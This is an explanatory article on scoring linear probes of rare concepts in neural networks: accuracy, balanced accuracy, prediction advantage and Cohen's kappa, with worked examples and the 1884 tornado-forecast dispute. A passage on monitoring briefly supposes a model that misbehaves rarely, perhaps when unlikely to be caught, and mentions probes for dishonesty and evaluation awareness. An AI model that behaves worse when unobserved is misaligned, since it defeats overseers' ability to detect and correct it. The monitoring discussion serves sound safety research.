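# Choosing an evaluation metric for linear probes of rare concepts: accuracy, Cohen's kappa and F1

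## What a linear probe measures and how its answers are counted

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict whether a concept is present in the network's input. The network stays frozen while the probe learns. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers, because they can take readings at many places in a network without changing what it does. Researchers have since used probes to look for concepts such as verb tense, spam and dishonesty in language models.

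Researchers usually report a probe's performance as one number. Many of the concepts they probe for are rare, and a probe for a rare concept can have very high accuracy, the share of answers that are right, without ever finding the concept. Researchers therefore use other measures, such as F1, which combines misses and false alarms into one figure, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the labels beyond what chance would give. Both are calculated from the same four counts, and this section explains where those counts come from.

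### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The version of BERT (an early language model from Google) probed in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (Bei, Chun and colleagues, 2026) has 768 activations per token. When the concept belongs to a whole passage, the researcher needs one list for the passage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used the activations at the last token of each prompt, while *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) averaged the activations over all tokens when probing for the language of a text.

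An activation's 768 numbers can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, so that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. One reason to expect this, given by Gurnee and colleagues, is that networks mostly add and multiply matrices, so a later layer can recover a concept stored as a direction with a single projection. A more complicated encoding would take extra parameters to decode.

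That argument is about convenience, and it doesn't hold for every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places, and others that found none. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A probe can also do poorly because the researcher defined the concept in the wrong way. The survey describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75%, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at one of the middle layers.

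A linear probe measures linear separability, which is how well a flat boundary divides the activations with the concept from those without it. This differs from how much information the activations contain. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can never add information about the input, yet their probes improved with depth. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. The deeper layers had put the information in a form that a linear classifier could use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that finding out whether the network itself uses the information requires interventions on the model.

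### Two ways to find a direction

The usual way to train a probe is logistic regression. Write h for the activation, w for the probe's weight vector (its direction) and b for a constant, the intercept. The probe's estimate of the probability that the concept is present is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average penalty over the labelled examples. The penalty is −log p where the concept is present and −log(1 − p) where it is absent. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

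A probe's direction can also be found without optimisation, by subtracting the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computes this direction at each of a model's 80 layers, with test-like contexts as the positive examples and contexts that look like real use as the negative ones.

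The two methods can give different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes how. Suppose the direction for an unrelated feature is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. A difference of means does not, because the unrelated feature averages out. The tilt is useful for test data that resemble the training data, and Marks and Tegmark restore it by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse covariance matrix, which gives classical linear discriminant analysis. In their experiments on true and false statements, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but interventions along the difference-of-means directions had more effect on the model's output. Two directions can therefore give the same counts of right and wrong answers without representing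 the concept equally well.

### From an activation to an answer

For example, a probe for words that express a cause might have the direction w = (0.6, −0.8, 0), which has length one, and the intercept b = −1.5. The numbers in this example are invented, and activations have only three components to keep the arithmetic short. For the token "therefore", the model computes the activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The probe's score is the projection of this activation on w, which is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.0. Adding the intercept gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. Since this is above one half, the probe's answer is "present".

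In "a letter for her", the word "for" does not express a cause. Its activation is (1.0, −0.5, 3.0) and its score is 1.0. The estimated probability is σ(−0.5), about 0.38, so the probe's answer is "absent".

A cut-off of one half on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the score w·h, because the probability exceeds one half exactly when w·h exceeds −b. This threshold is 1.5 in the example. If the researcher required a probability of 0.9 instead, the threshold would rise to 1.5 + ln 9, or about 3.7, and the probe would label "therefore" absent as well. The direction w would not change, so "therefore" would still score higher than "for".

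Direction and threshold are therefore separate choices, although logistic regression provides both. The difference between the two class means gives only a direction, so the threshold has to be set another way, for instance at the midpoint between the average scores of the two classes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors, uses logistic regression but still sets the threshold in a separate step, using the scores of examples left out of each fit of the probe.

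Training choices can also move the threshold unintentionally. Bei and colleagues had only 17 training tokens for causality, so they gave each one about 150 times the weight of a token from the largest class to stop the probe from ignoring them. In the ideal case, where the logistic formula fits the data exactly, such weights change only b.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a probe's score, which is computed for a single prompt, from its accuracy, which is computed over a set of held-out examples. A threshold turns each score into a yes/no answer. Most of the common metrics are calculated from these answers, so they depend on both the probe's direction and the threshold, and a bad value does not show which of them caused it.

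### Why the concepts are so often rare

Much of the rarity comes from labelling every token. Bei and colleagues labelled 5,088 tokens from the opening five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* for four elements of narrative. About 70% of the tokens belong to none of the four. Characters account for 23.1%, time for 3.5%, space for 2.7% and causality for 0.5%, or 25 tokens. Causation is a common idea in novels, but few individual words express it.

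Splitting categories into yes/no questions also lowers the share of "yes" answers. Gurnee and colleagues turned each categorical label into a set of one-versus-all questions, such as whether a text is French or not. With nine languages in equal shares, the answer to each question is "yes" for one text in nine, and finer categories would lower that share.

The concepts a network uses internally may also be rare. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into many features. Researchers at Anthropic explain in the Transformer Circuits Thread that its training penalty leaves only a very small fraction of the features active on a typical input. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for the small language model Pythia-70M, features with a close match in a reference autoencoder had a median firing rate of at least 2.5% of tokens,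 while features without one fired on 0.8 to 1.0%. If such features are any guide to a model's own concepts, the right answer for a probe of one of those concepts will be "absent" on most inputs.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) considers a safety problem in which a model misbehaves only rarely, perhaps when it is unlikely to be caught. A monitor for such a model would have thousands of ordinary examples to learn from and very few bad ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had tested probes with positives making up as little as 5% of the data. Tyagi and Heimersheim used a much smaller share in a spam task, training on as few as one to ten positives and 1,750 negatives.

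Scarce positives also make test results less reliable. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, randomly resampled a validation set 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of one result. It had to discard 3,491 of the resamples because they contained only one class.

### The four counts

Every test input has a label, either "present" or "absent", and the probe answers with one of the same two values. The confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each of the four combinations of label and answer occurs. True positives (TP) are inputs with the concept that the probe marks "present", and false negatives (FN) are inputs with the concept that it marks "absent". False positives (FP) are inputs without the concept that it marks "present", and true negatives (TN) are inputs without the concept that it marks "absent".

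The margins of this table give two shares of the test inputs. The prevalence, π, is the share labeled "present", or (TP + FN) divided by the total. The predicted-positive rate, q, is the share for which the probe answers "present", or (TP + FP) divided by the total. Prevalence depends on the test set, not the probe, and may differ from the concept's frequency in the world. For two-word phrases such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues put together 2,000 sequences with the phrase and 8,000 near misses, a prevalence of 20% that no ordinary text would have. Tyagi and Heimersheim were interested in scarcity but tested on sets that were half positive.

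Three further rates describe the probe's errors:

- Precision is the share of "present" answers that are right, TP/(TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of true instances that the probe finds, TP/(TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that the probe wrongly marks "present", FP/(FP + TN).

For causality, Bei and colleagues report a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.75 on a test set of 1,527 tokens. Only eight of those tokens had the label, so the rates correspond to six hits, two misses and six false alarms. When a concept is this rare, the counts help show how far to trust the second decimal, since one more hit would have raised recall to 0.875.

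Precision and recall can also hint at what a direction represents. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests something broader than the label, or a mixture of unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as French nouns when the label was French text. But the threshold and the class weights used in training also affect both rates, so a large gap between them is only a hint.

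Precision and recall don't mean the same thing in every paper. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the concept label as a prediction of when a neuron or direction is active, whereas a probe is treated as a prediction of the label. The paper's recall is therefore precision in the sense used for probes, and vice versa.

### Two probes on one test set

Suppose a test set has 10,000 tokens, and 100 of them have the concept. Probe A labels every token "absent". Probe B correctly labels 80 of the 100 "present" and wrongly labels 120 other tokens "present".

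| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 0 | 80 |
| False negatives (FN) | 100 | 20 |
| False positives (FP) | 0 | 120 |
| True negatives (TN) | 9,900 | 9,780 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The prevalence is 0.01 for both probes because they run on the same tokens. Probe B labels 200 tokens "present", so its predicted-positive rate is 0.02. Its precision is 80/200 = 0.40, its recall is 80/100 = 0.80, and its false-positive rate is 120/9,900, about 0.012. Probe A's predicted-positive rate, recall and false-positive rate are all zero, and its precision is undefined (0/0).

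Once the test set has fixed the total and the prevalence, only two quantities are left for the probe to determine, its recall and its false-positive rate. Everything else in the column follows from them. The predicted-positive rate, for example, is

q = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate,

which for Probe B is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.0121 = 0.02. A single score has to fold two kinds of error into one figure, so any formula for it implies some rate of exchange between misses and false alarms, whether or not the person using it has thought about what that rate should be.

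Probe A's column would look the same whether its direction was useless or excellent, because a high enough threshold gives these counts for any direction. Probe B's 120 false positives are ambiguous too: they may come from a direction that mixes the concept with something else, or from a good direction with too low a threshold. Which single number, if any, shows how well a probe's direction captures the concept?

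## Why accuracy rewards a probe that always answers "absent"

Accuracy, the simplest candidate, is (TP + TN) divided by the total. Probe A correctly classifies the 9,900 tokens that lack the concept, so its accuracy is 99.0%. Probe B correctly classifies 80 + 9,780 = 9,860 tokens, so its accuracy is 98.6%. Probe A therefore scores higher, even though its answers don't depend on the activations.

### How the negatives take over

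Accuracy is an average of the success rates on the two classes, weighted by how common each class is. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, give the formula, which in the terms used here is

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate).

The first term is at most π. At a prevalence of 1%, finding every instance of the concept rather than none adds one percentage point to a probe's accuracy, and a false-positive rate of about 1% cancels that gain. Probe B's true positives add 0.8 points to its accuracy, and its false positives subtract 1.2.

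The table below keeps Probe B's recall (0.80) and false-positive rate (0.012) fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Most that recall can add | Accuracy of always-absent | Accuracy at Probe B's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 10 points | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| 1% | 1 point | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 99.9% | 98.8% |

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into one table, with 28 tornadoes correctly forecast, 23 missed, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, which gives an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert thought Finley had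 wrongly assumed that the two kinds of forecast were equally difficult.

### Precision has to exceed one half

A probe with TP true positives, FP false positives and TN true negatives classifies TP + TN examples correctly. On the same data, the always-absent probe classifies every negative correctly, which is FP + TN examples. The difference is TP − FP, so a probe beats always-absent on accuracy only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above one half.

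Finley's forecasts fail this test, with 28 true positives and 72 false alarms, and so does Probe B, with 80 and 120. The test does not depend on recall, so a probe that found only one of the 100 positive tokens and raised no false alarms would pass, even though Probe B finds 80.

The causality probe from *Pride and Prejudice* found six of the eight causal tokens, but it is no more accurate than a probe that always answers "absent". It missed two causal tokens and raised six false alarms, which makes eight errors. The always-absent probe would also make eight errors, one for each causal token, so both are 99.5% accurate.

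Equivalently, a probe beats the always-absent probe on accuracy when its recall divided by its false-positive rate exceeds (1 − π)/π, which is 99 when the prevalence is 1%. Probe B's ratio is 66. With the same direction and threshold, it would beat the always-absent probe on any test set with a prevalence above about 1.5%. A probe can therefore fail to beat the always-absent probe because its direction is poor or just because the concept is very rare.

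### When the ranking is right

If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, Probe A is the better choice, because it makes 100 errors and Probe B makes 140. Someone who has to act on each answer would then do better to assume that the concept is absent than to use Probe B.

Suppose instead that a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1, Probe A's errors total 100c and Probe B's total 20c + 120, so Probe B is better when c is above 1.5. The precision any probe needs to beat always-absent falls from one half to 1/(1 + c). If missing a case of misbehaviour were 100 times as bad as investigating an innocent one, a monitor with a precision of 1% would be worth having.

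Whether a representation carries a concept depends on whether activations with the concept lie further along the direction than activations without it, regardless of how serious each kind of error is. Probe B answered "present" on 200 tokens and was right on 80 of them, whereas about two would have been right if those answers had fallen on tokens at random. Similarly, Finley made 28 correct tornado forecasts, and CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, estimates that chance would have given about two. Both sets of answers contain a lot of information about a rare event, but both are less accurate than always answering "absent" or "no tornado".

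### Reporting the majority baseline

The simplest fix is to report the accuracy of always answering "absent" next to the probe's own. An accuracy of 98.6% sounds excellent on its own, but the comparison would show that the probe does worse than always answering "absent", which scores 99.0%.

This figure is the majority baseline, and no guessing strategy does better. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) defines the baseline for a metric as the best expected score among classifiers that mark a random share θ of the inputs "present". For accuracy, the expected score is θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π). This is linear in θ, so the best score is at θ = 0 or θ = 1. For a rare concept it is at θ = 0, which means answering "absent" every time. The paper recommends that any new model should beat this baseline.

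Researchers miss the problem even when the imbalance is mild. In a well-known dataset on survival after breast cancer surgery, the smaller class makes up 26.5% of the cases, so a classifier that always predicts the larger class has an error rate of 26.5%. *The Prediction Advantage* (El-Yaniv, Geifman and Wiener, 2017) lists nine publications that reported classifiers with error rates close to that figure or worse.

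They propose the prediction advantage, which is one minus the ratio of the classifier's error rate to the baseline's. For a rare concept this simplifies to (TP − FP)/(TP + FN), so a probe that always answers "absent" gets 0 and a perfect probe gets 1. Probe B gets −0.40. Dividing by the baseline's error rate makes it easier to compare concepts of different rarity. For example, an accuracy of 98.6% would score +0.72 for a concept with a prevalence of 5%.

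"Meaningless" is too strong a word for a probe with a negative prediction advantage, though El-Yaniv and colleagues use it for any classifier that the constant answer would beat. On a fixed test set, the prediction advantage ranks probes in the same order as accuracy, so it too treats all errors as equally bad. The paper also defines a version that weights errors differently, and when a miss counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, Probe B's score rises from −0.40 to +0.68. Comparing a probe with the constant answer can show that its accuracy figure is uninformative, but it doesn't make accuracy a measure of the probe's direction.

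### Balanced accuracy

A second repair changes the weights. Balanced accuracy is the plain mean of the success rates on the two classes:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate)/2.

Probe A gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50. Probe B gets (0.80 + 0.988)/2 = 0.894, the same as its accuracy at 50% prevalence in the table above. The always-absent probe no longer scores highest, and no other probe that gives constant or random answers has an expected score above 0.50.

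In the tornado dispute, the philosopher C. S. Peirce answered Finley in 1884 with a score equal to recall minus the false-positive rate. This is balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5. According to Murphy, Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster made some of the predictions and a random one made the rest, and he used the infallible forecaster's share as the measure of success. Finley scored 0.523.

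Chicco and colleagues defend the measure with a similar thought experiment, in which three students copy 25%, 50% or 75% of the correct answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. In their simulations, Peirce's score, which they call bookmaker informedness, recovered the copied share regardless of the proportion of "yes" answers in the key or in the students' guesses. Probe B's score is 0.788, so its counts are what we would expect from a probe that was given 79% of the labels and guessed the rest. Balanced accuracy is therefore a good test of whether a probe for a rare concept does better than guessing.

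Balanced accuracy is much less informative about false alarms than about misses. Probe B's 120 false alarms are divided by 9,900 negatives, so removing all of them would raise its balanced accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.900. Finding two more of the missed tokens would raise it slightly more. In general, one miss counts as much as (1 − π)/π false alarms, where π is the concept's frequency in the test set. Here that is 99 false alarms. Balanced accuracy therefore also fixes the relative weight of misses and false alarms, and that weight depends on how rare the concept is in the test set.

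A third probe, C, might find 90 of the 100 positive tokens and wrongly mark 990 others. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.90, slightly above Probe B's, although 11 out of 12 of its "present" answers would be wrong. Anyone who read the marked tokens to learn what the probe's direction represents would see mostly unrelated text.

Chicco and colleagues give a more extreme case. A medical test finds 100 of 101 sick people but also marks 5,000 of 99,900 healthy people as sick. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97 and its precision is about 0.02. They point out that the test is still useful, because a positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before and a negative result nearly rules it out. But almost everyone who tests positive is healthy, and the balanced accuracy doesn't show that.

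Half of the balanced accuracy score also comes from the positives, however few there are. For the causality probe, one more hit would raise balanced accuracy by more than six points, while one more false alarm would lower it by about 0.03 points.

### Training can produce an always-absent probe

Ordinary training can produce a probe that almost always answers "absent", even when its direction separates the two classes well.

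To make as few errors as possible, a probe should answer "present" only when the probability of the concept, given the activation, is above one half. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, write the log-odds of that probability as a sum of two parts:

log-odds = log(π/(1 − π)) + log(likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the activation is among positives than among negatives. At a prevalence of 1%, the log prior odds are about −4.6, so the ratio has to exceed 99 before "present" is more likely to be correct than "absent". An example whose activation is 50 times as common among positives has only about a 34% chance of being positive, so the probe answers "absent". If few activations have a higher ratio than that, the most accurate probe will rarely answer "present".

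Logistic regression learns the first part through its intercept. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, studied what happens when the number of negatives, N, grows while the number of positives stays the same. In one example with a single input variable x, the negatives follow a standard normal distribution and the only positive lies at x = 1. The first three columns below are Owen's results, rounded. The last is the value of x at which the estimated probability reaches one half.

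| Negatives (N) | Intercept | Weight | Cut-off on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.19 | 1.57 | 2.0 |
| 100 | −5.15 | 1.07 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | −7.42 | 1.01 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | −9.71 | 1.00 | 9.7 |
| 100,000 | −12.01 | 1.00 | 12.0 |

As N grows, the weight converges to 1 while the intercept keeps falling, roughly as −log N. No training point reaches the cut-off in any row, so the fitted classifier labels them all "absent", including the positive one. Its accuracy rises towards 100% as N grows.

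With more than one variable, the limiting weights form a useful direction. If the negatives are normally distributed, the weights converge to Marks and Tegmark's corrected difference of means, with the covariance matrix taken from the negatives alone. In Owen's test on real data for 29,812 chemical compounds, replacing the 608 active compounds with a single point at their average moved the intercept from −3.7 to −10.1, but the six weights changed little compared with their sampling error. Glasserman and Li proved that the intercept diverges and the weights converge for a wide class of linear classifiers, although for some loss functions the limiting direction differs from that of logistic regression.

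These theorems assume that the negatives surround the positives' average on all sides, which can be false for probes. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a flat boundary can often separate a handful of positives from all the negatives. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, and the probe can classify every training example correctly. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the solution finite. But a strong penalty also pulls every estimated probability towards the concept's prevalence in the training data, which is far below one half for a rare concept.

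A common response is to rebalance the training data by duplicating positives or discarding negatives. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, describes simulations of this for logistic regression by van den Goorbergh and colleagues. They found that moving the threshold could match any gain in recall from rebalancing, and that the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the probability of the rare class. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular rebalancing method, describes a comparison of 1,566 prediction models built from health records. Rebalancing generally did not improve their AUROC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Activations may behave differently from clinical data, but when a probe almost never answers "present", it makes sense to try a lower threshold before retraining it.

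## Cohen's kappa: subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts from a probe's accuracy the part it could have got by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions that followed.

Raw agreement between people misleads in the same way as accuracy. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a university teaching page, describes two observers who agree on 68% of their subjects by chance alone. Their ratings are statistically independent, so knowing one observer's rating doesn't help to predict the other's, yet 68% doesn't sound much worse than the 80% of another pair.

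Myrick Doolittle introduced the formula in 1888, long before Cohen and four years after Finley published the tornado forecasts. Meteorologists now call it the Heidke skill score.

To use kappa for a probe, researchers treat the labels as one rater and the probe as the other. The arithmetic stays the same, but every disagreement now counts as an error by the probe. The test set fixes π, the share of examples labeled "present", while the researcher can change q, the share the probe classifies as "present", by moving the threshold.

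### The calculation

The observed agreement, p_o, is simply the probe's accuracy. For the agreement expected by chance, p_e, imagine shuffling the probe's answers at random among the test inputs. The number of "present" answers stays the same, but they no longer have anything to do with the activations. A shuffled answer and a label are both "present" with probability πq, and both "absent" with probability (1 − π)(1 − q), so

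p_e = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q).

Chance leaves a gap of 1 − p_e between itself and perfect agreement. Kappa is the share of that gap that the probe closes:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a probe that does worse than chance gets a negative value.

Probe A never answers "present", so q = 0 and p_e = 0.99. Its accuracy is also 0.99, and its kappa is 0. Probe B has π = 0.01 and q = 0.02, so p_e = 0.0002 + 0.9702 = 0.9704. Its accuracy is 0.986, which gives

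κ = (0.986 − 0.9704)/(1 − 0.9704) = 0.0156/0.0296 ≈ 0.527.

Counting errors gives the same result. Probe B makes 140 errors, which is 53% fewer than the 296 it would make on average if its 200 "present" answers were scattered at random.

The table adds the other examples from the previous section.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Chance agreement (p_e) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A (always absent) | 99.0% | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0 |
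| Probe B | 98.6% | 0.894 | 0.970 | 0.527 |
| Probe C | 90.0% | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.137 |
| Causality probe | 99.5% | 0.873 | 0.987 | 0.597 |
| Finley's forecasts | 96.6% | 0.761 | 0.947 | 0.355 |

The causality probe had the same accuracy as a probe that always answers "absent", but its kappa is 0.60, compared with 0 for the other probe. Probe B also has a much higher kappa than Probe C, which found ten more positive tokens but had 870 more false positives. Probe C had slightly higher balanced accuracy.

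The difference comes from how the measures weigh misses against false alarms. Accuracy weighs them equally, and balanced accuracy counts one miss as 99 false alarms at this prevalence. For kappa, the weighting depends on the probe. Finding one more positive token would raise Probe B's kappa by 0.0049, and raising one fewer false alarm would increase it by 0.0018, so one miss counts as about 2.7 false alarms. For Probe C, which has many false alarms, one miss counts as about 12. These rates seem closer to what most people would want for a rare concept than 1 or 99, but they follow from kappa's formula, and nobody chose them to reflect how harmful each error is.

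### Guessing scores zero on average

The difference between observed and expected agreement can also be written as

p_o − p_e = 2(TP/N − πq),

where N is the number of test inputs. Kappa is therefore positive exactly when the probe has more true positives than chance would give it. Probe B has 80, and chance would give it 2.

This also shows that a probe that marks a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs "present" has an expected kappa of exactly 0, whatever the prevalence and however large that number is. On average, a share π of the chosen inputs will be positives, so the expected value of TP/N is πq and the expected numerator is 0. The denominator depends only on π and q, which are the same for every random draw, so the expected kappa is also 0.

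Unlike kappa, accuracy has a chance baseline that varies by dataset. Van de Bijl and colleagues calculated the best score that guessing can achieve on eight public datasets. For kappa it was 0 on all eight, but for accuracy it ranged from 54.1% to 88.3%, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret an accuracy figure.

*The Problem with Kappa* (Powers, 2012) mentions a computational linguist who had the word "water" always tagged as a noun because it usually is one. This raises accuracy without requiring the tagger to tell nouns from verbs. Kappa for the occurrences of that word would be 0, and it would rise only if the tagger began to identify the verbs.

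Not every measure in the kappa family gives pure guessing a score of 0. Scott's pi, which Fleiss later extended to more than two raters, estimates chance agreement by assuming that both raters draw their labels from the same distribution. Powers calculated Scott's pi for pure guessing when 80% of the labels are positive but the classifier answers "positive" only 20% of the time. The result was −0.36, while Cohen's kappa was 0. Papers that report "kappa" for a probe should specify the version.

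Random guessing gives a kappa of zero only on average, so a single guessing probe can score above or below zero. This hardly matters on the 10,000-token test set. A probe that marked 200 tokens at random would have a kappa with a standard deviation of about 0.009, so a kappa of 0.527 can't be luck. It matters more on the causality test set, which has only eight positives among its 1,527 tokens. A probe that marked 12 tokens at random would hit at least one of the eight about 6% of the time, and a single hit would give it a kappa of 0.09.

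Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, warn that estimates of kappa typically have large standard errors when the classes are very uneven. This happens because kappa's denominator, 1 − p_e, is small. For the causality probe it is about 0.013, and any change in accuracy is divided by that number. One more hit would raise the probe's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points but would raise its kappa from 0.60 to 0.66, and one fewer would lower its kappa to 0.52. With only eight positives, the second decimal of kappa is mostly noise and the first is uncertain.

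### Chance depends on the probe

The error rate expected by chance is

1 − p_e = π + q(1 − 2π).

Kappa compares each probe with its own random guesser, which answers "present" as often as the probe does. For a rare concept, the guesser's error rate is close to π + q, so it rises with the number of "present" answers. On the same test set, the guesser would make 100 errors for Probe A, 296 for Probe B and about 1,158 for Probe C.

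Probe C gets a positive kappa because it makes fewer errors than a guesser who answers "present" 1,080 times at random. It still makes 1,000 errors, ten times as many as a probe that always answers "absent". A positive kappa means that the probe's answers are related to the labels, but following those answers can still lead to more mistakes than ignoring them.

The highest kappa a probe can reach also depends on q. If a probe marks more tokens than there are positives, some of its answers have to be false alarms, and if it marks fewer, it has to miss some positives. The ceiling is

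κ_max = 1 − |q − π|/(1 − p_e),

which equals 1 only when q = π. Probe B marks 200 tokens when only 100 are positive. Even if it had found all 100, its kappa would have been 0.662. A probe that marked only 50 tokens, all of them correctly, would reach 0.664. Probe C's ceiling is 0.154.

So Probe B's 0.527 has two causes. The probe missed some positives that it could have found with 200 "present" answers, and 200 was more than the number of positives in the test set. A different threshold might fix the excess, but 0.527 alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the threshold and how much from the direction.

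Reporting q and π next to kappa is safer than dividing kappa by its ceiling to remove the effect of q, because readers can then see whether q and π differ and work out the ceiling themselves. Dividing would give Probe B 0.80 and Probe C 0.89, which reverses their order. When q is larger than π, the ratio simplifies to (recall − q)/(1 − q), which doesn't penalize a probe for most of its surplus "present" answers. Balanced accuracy has the same weakness.

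### Two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described cases in which raters agreed on nearly everything and still got a low kappa. Three years later Byrt and colleagues separated two causes, now called the prevalence paradox and the bias paradox. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, review this debate and add their own objection.

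The prevalence paradox is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. Probe B is an example, with an accuracy of 98.6% and a kappa of 0.527. *Alzheimer's Disease Brain Network Mining* (Moayedikia and Fin, 2025) reports a slightly lower accuracy for its diagnostic classifier, 97.99%, but a kappa of 0.962. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.47, compared with 0.97 for Probe B. The diagnostic classifier could therefore improve on chance by much more than Probe B could, and it achieved nearly all of that possible improvement.

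Two doctors who agree about 986 patients in 1,000 may reasonably object to having their agreement called mediocre. For a probe of a rare concept, though, the researcher wants kappa to be low in this situation, because most of the agreement is on negatives that any probe could get right by answering "absent". The paradox is a problem mainly when someone compares kappas from test sets with different prevalences, or takes a low kappa as a sign of a bad probe without checking how rare the concept was.

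The bias paradox is that, for a fixed level of raw agreement, kappa is lower for raters who use the categories at similar rates than for raters who use them at different rates. Warrens (2010) proved this in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa*. The result seems backwards because similar rates look like a kind of agreement.

The four probes below each make 140 errors on the same test set of 10,000 tokens, so they all have an accuracy of 98.6%.

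| Misses | False alarms | q | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.986 | −0.006 |
| 70 | 70 | 1.0% | 0.980 | 0.293 |
| 20 | 120 | 2.0% | 0.970 | 0.527 |
| 0 | 140 | 2.4% | 0.966 | 0.582 |

The paradox is that the probe in the second row outputs "present" exactly as often as it appears in the labels, yet its kappa is well below that of Probe B in the third row. But q also differs from π in the first row, and kappa there is the lowest of all. When the concept is rare, kappa at a given accuracy rises steadily with q, regardless of how close q is to π.

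This doesn't seem to be a defect here. The probe in the second row found 30 of the 100 positives, Probe B found 80, and the probe in the last row found all of them. Someone who wants to know whether the direction represents the concept would probably rank the probes in the same order as kappa does, though someone who weights all errors equally would have no preference among the four.

Byrt and colleagues proposed a version of kappa adjusted for both prevalence and bias, to be reported alongside the original. With two categories it equals 2p_o − 1, which is accuracy on another scale. Probe A would get 0.98 and Probe B 0.972, so the adjusted kappa, like accuracy, ranks the always-absent probe first. The adjustment removes the effect of prevalence, which counts as a distortion when comparing two doctors but is most of the reason to use kappa for a rare concept.

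Cicchetti and Feinstein preferred to report agreement on the positive cases and agreement on the negative cases separately. Their measure of agreement on the positive cases is identical to F1.

### Verbal scales

Many papers describe kappa values in words. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They based the cut-offs on personal opinion. Fleiss suggested equally arbitrary ones, with values above 0.75 excellent and values below 0.40 poor. Finley's tornado forecasts, with a kappa of 0.355, would be "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Fleiss's.

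The words were meant to describe agreement between two people, but researchers now use them for classifiers too. Moayedikia and Fin describe their classifier's kappa as showing "almost perfect agreement" and the best competing method's kappa as weak.

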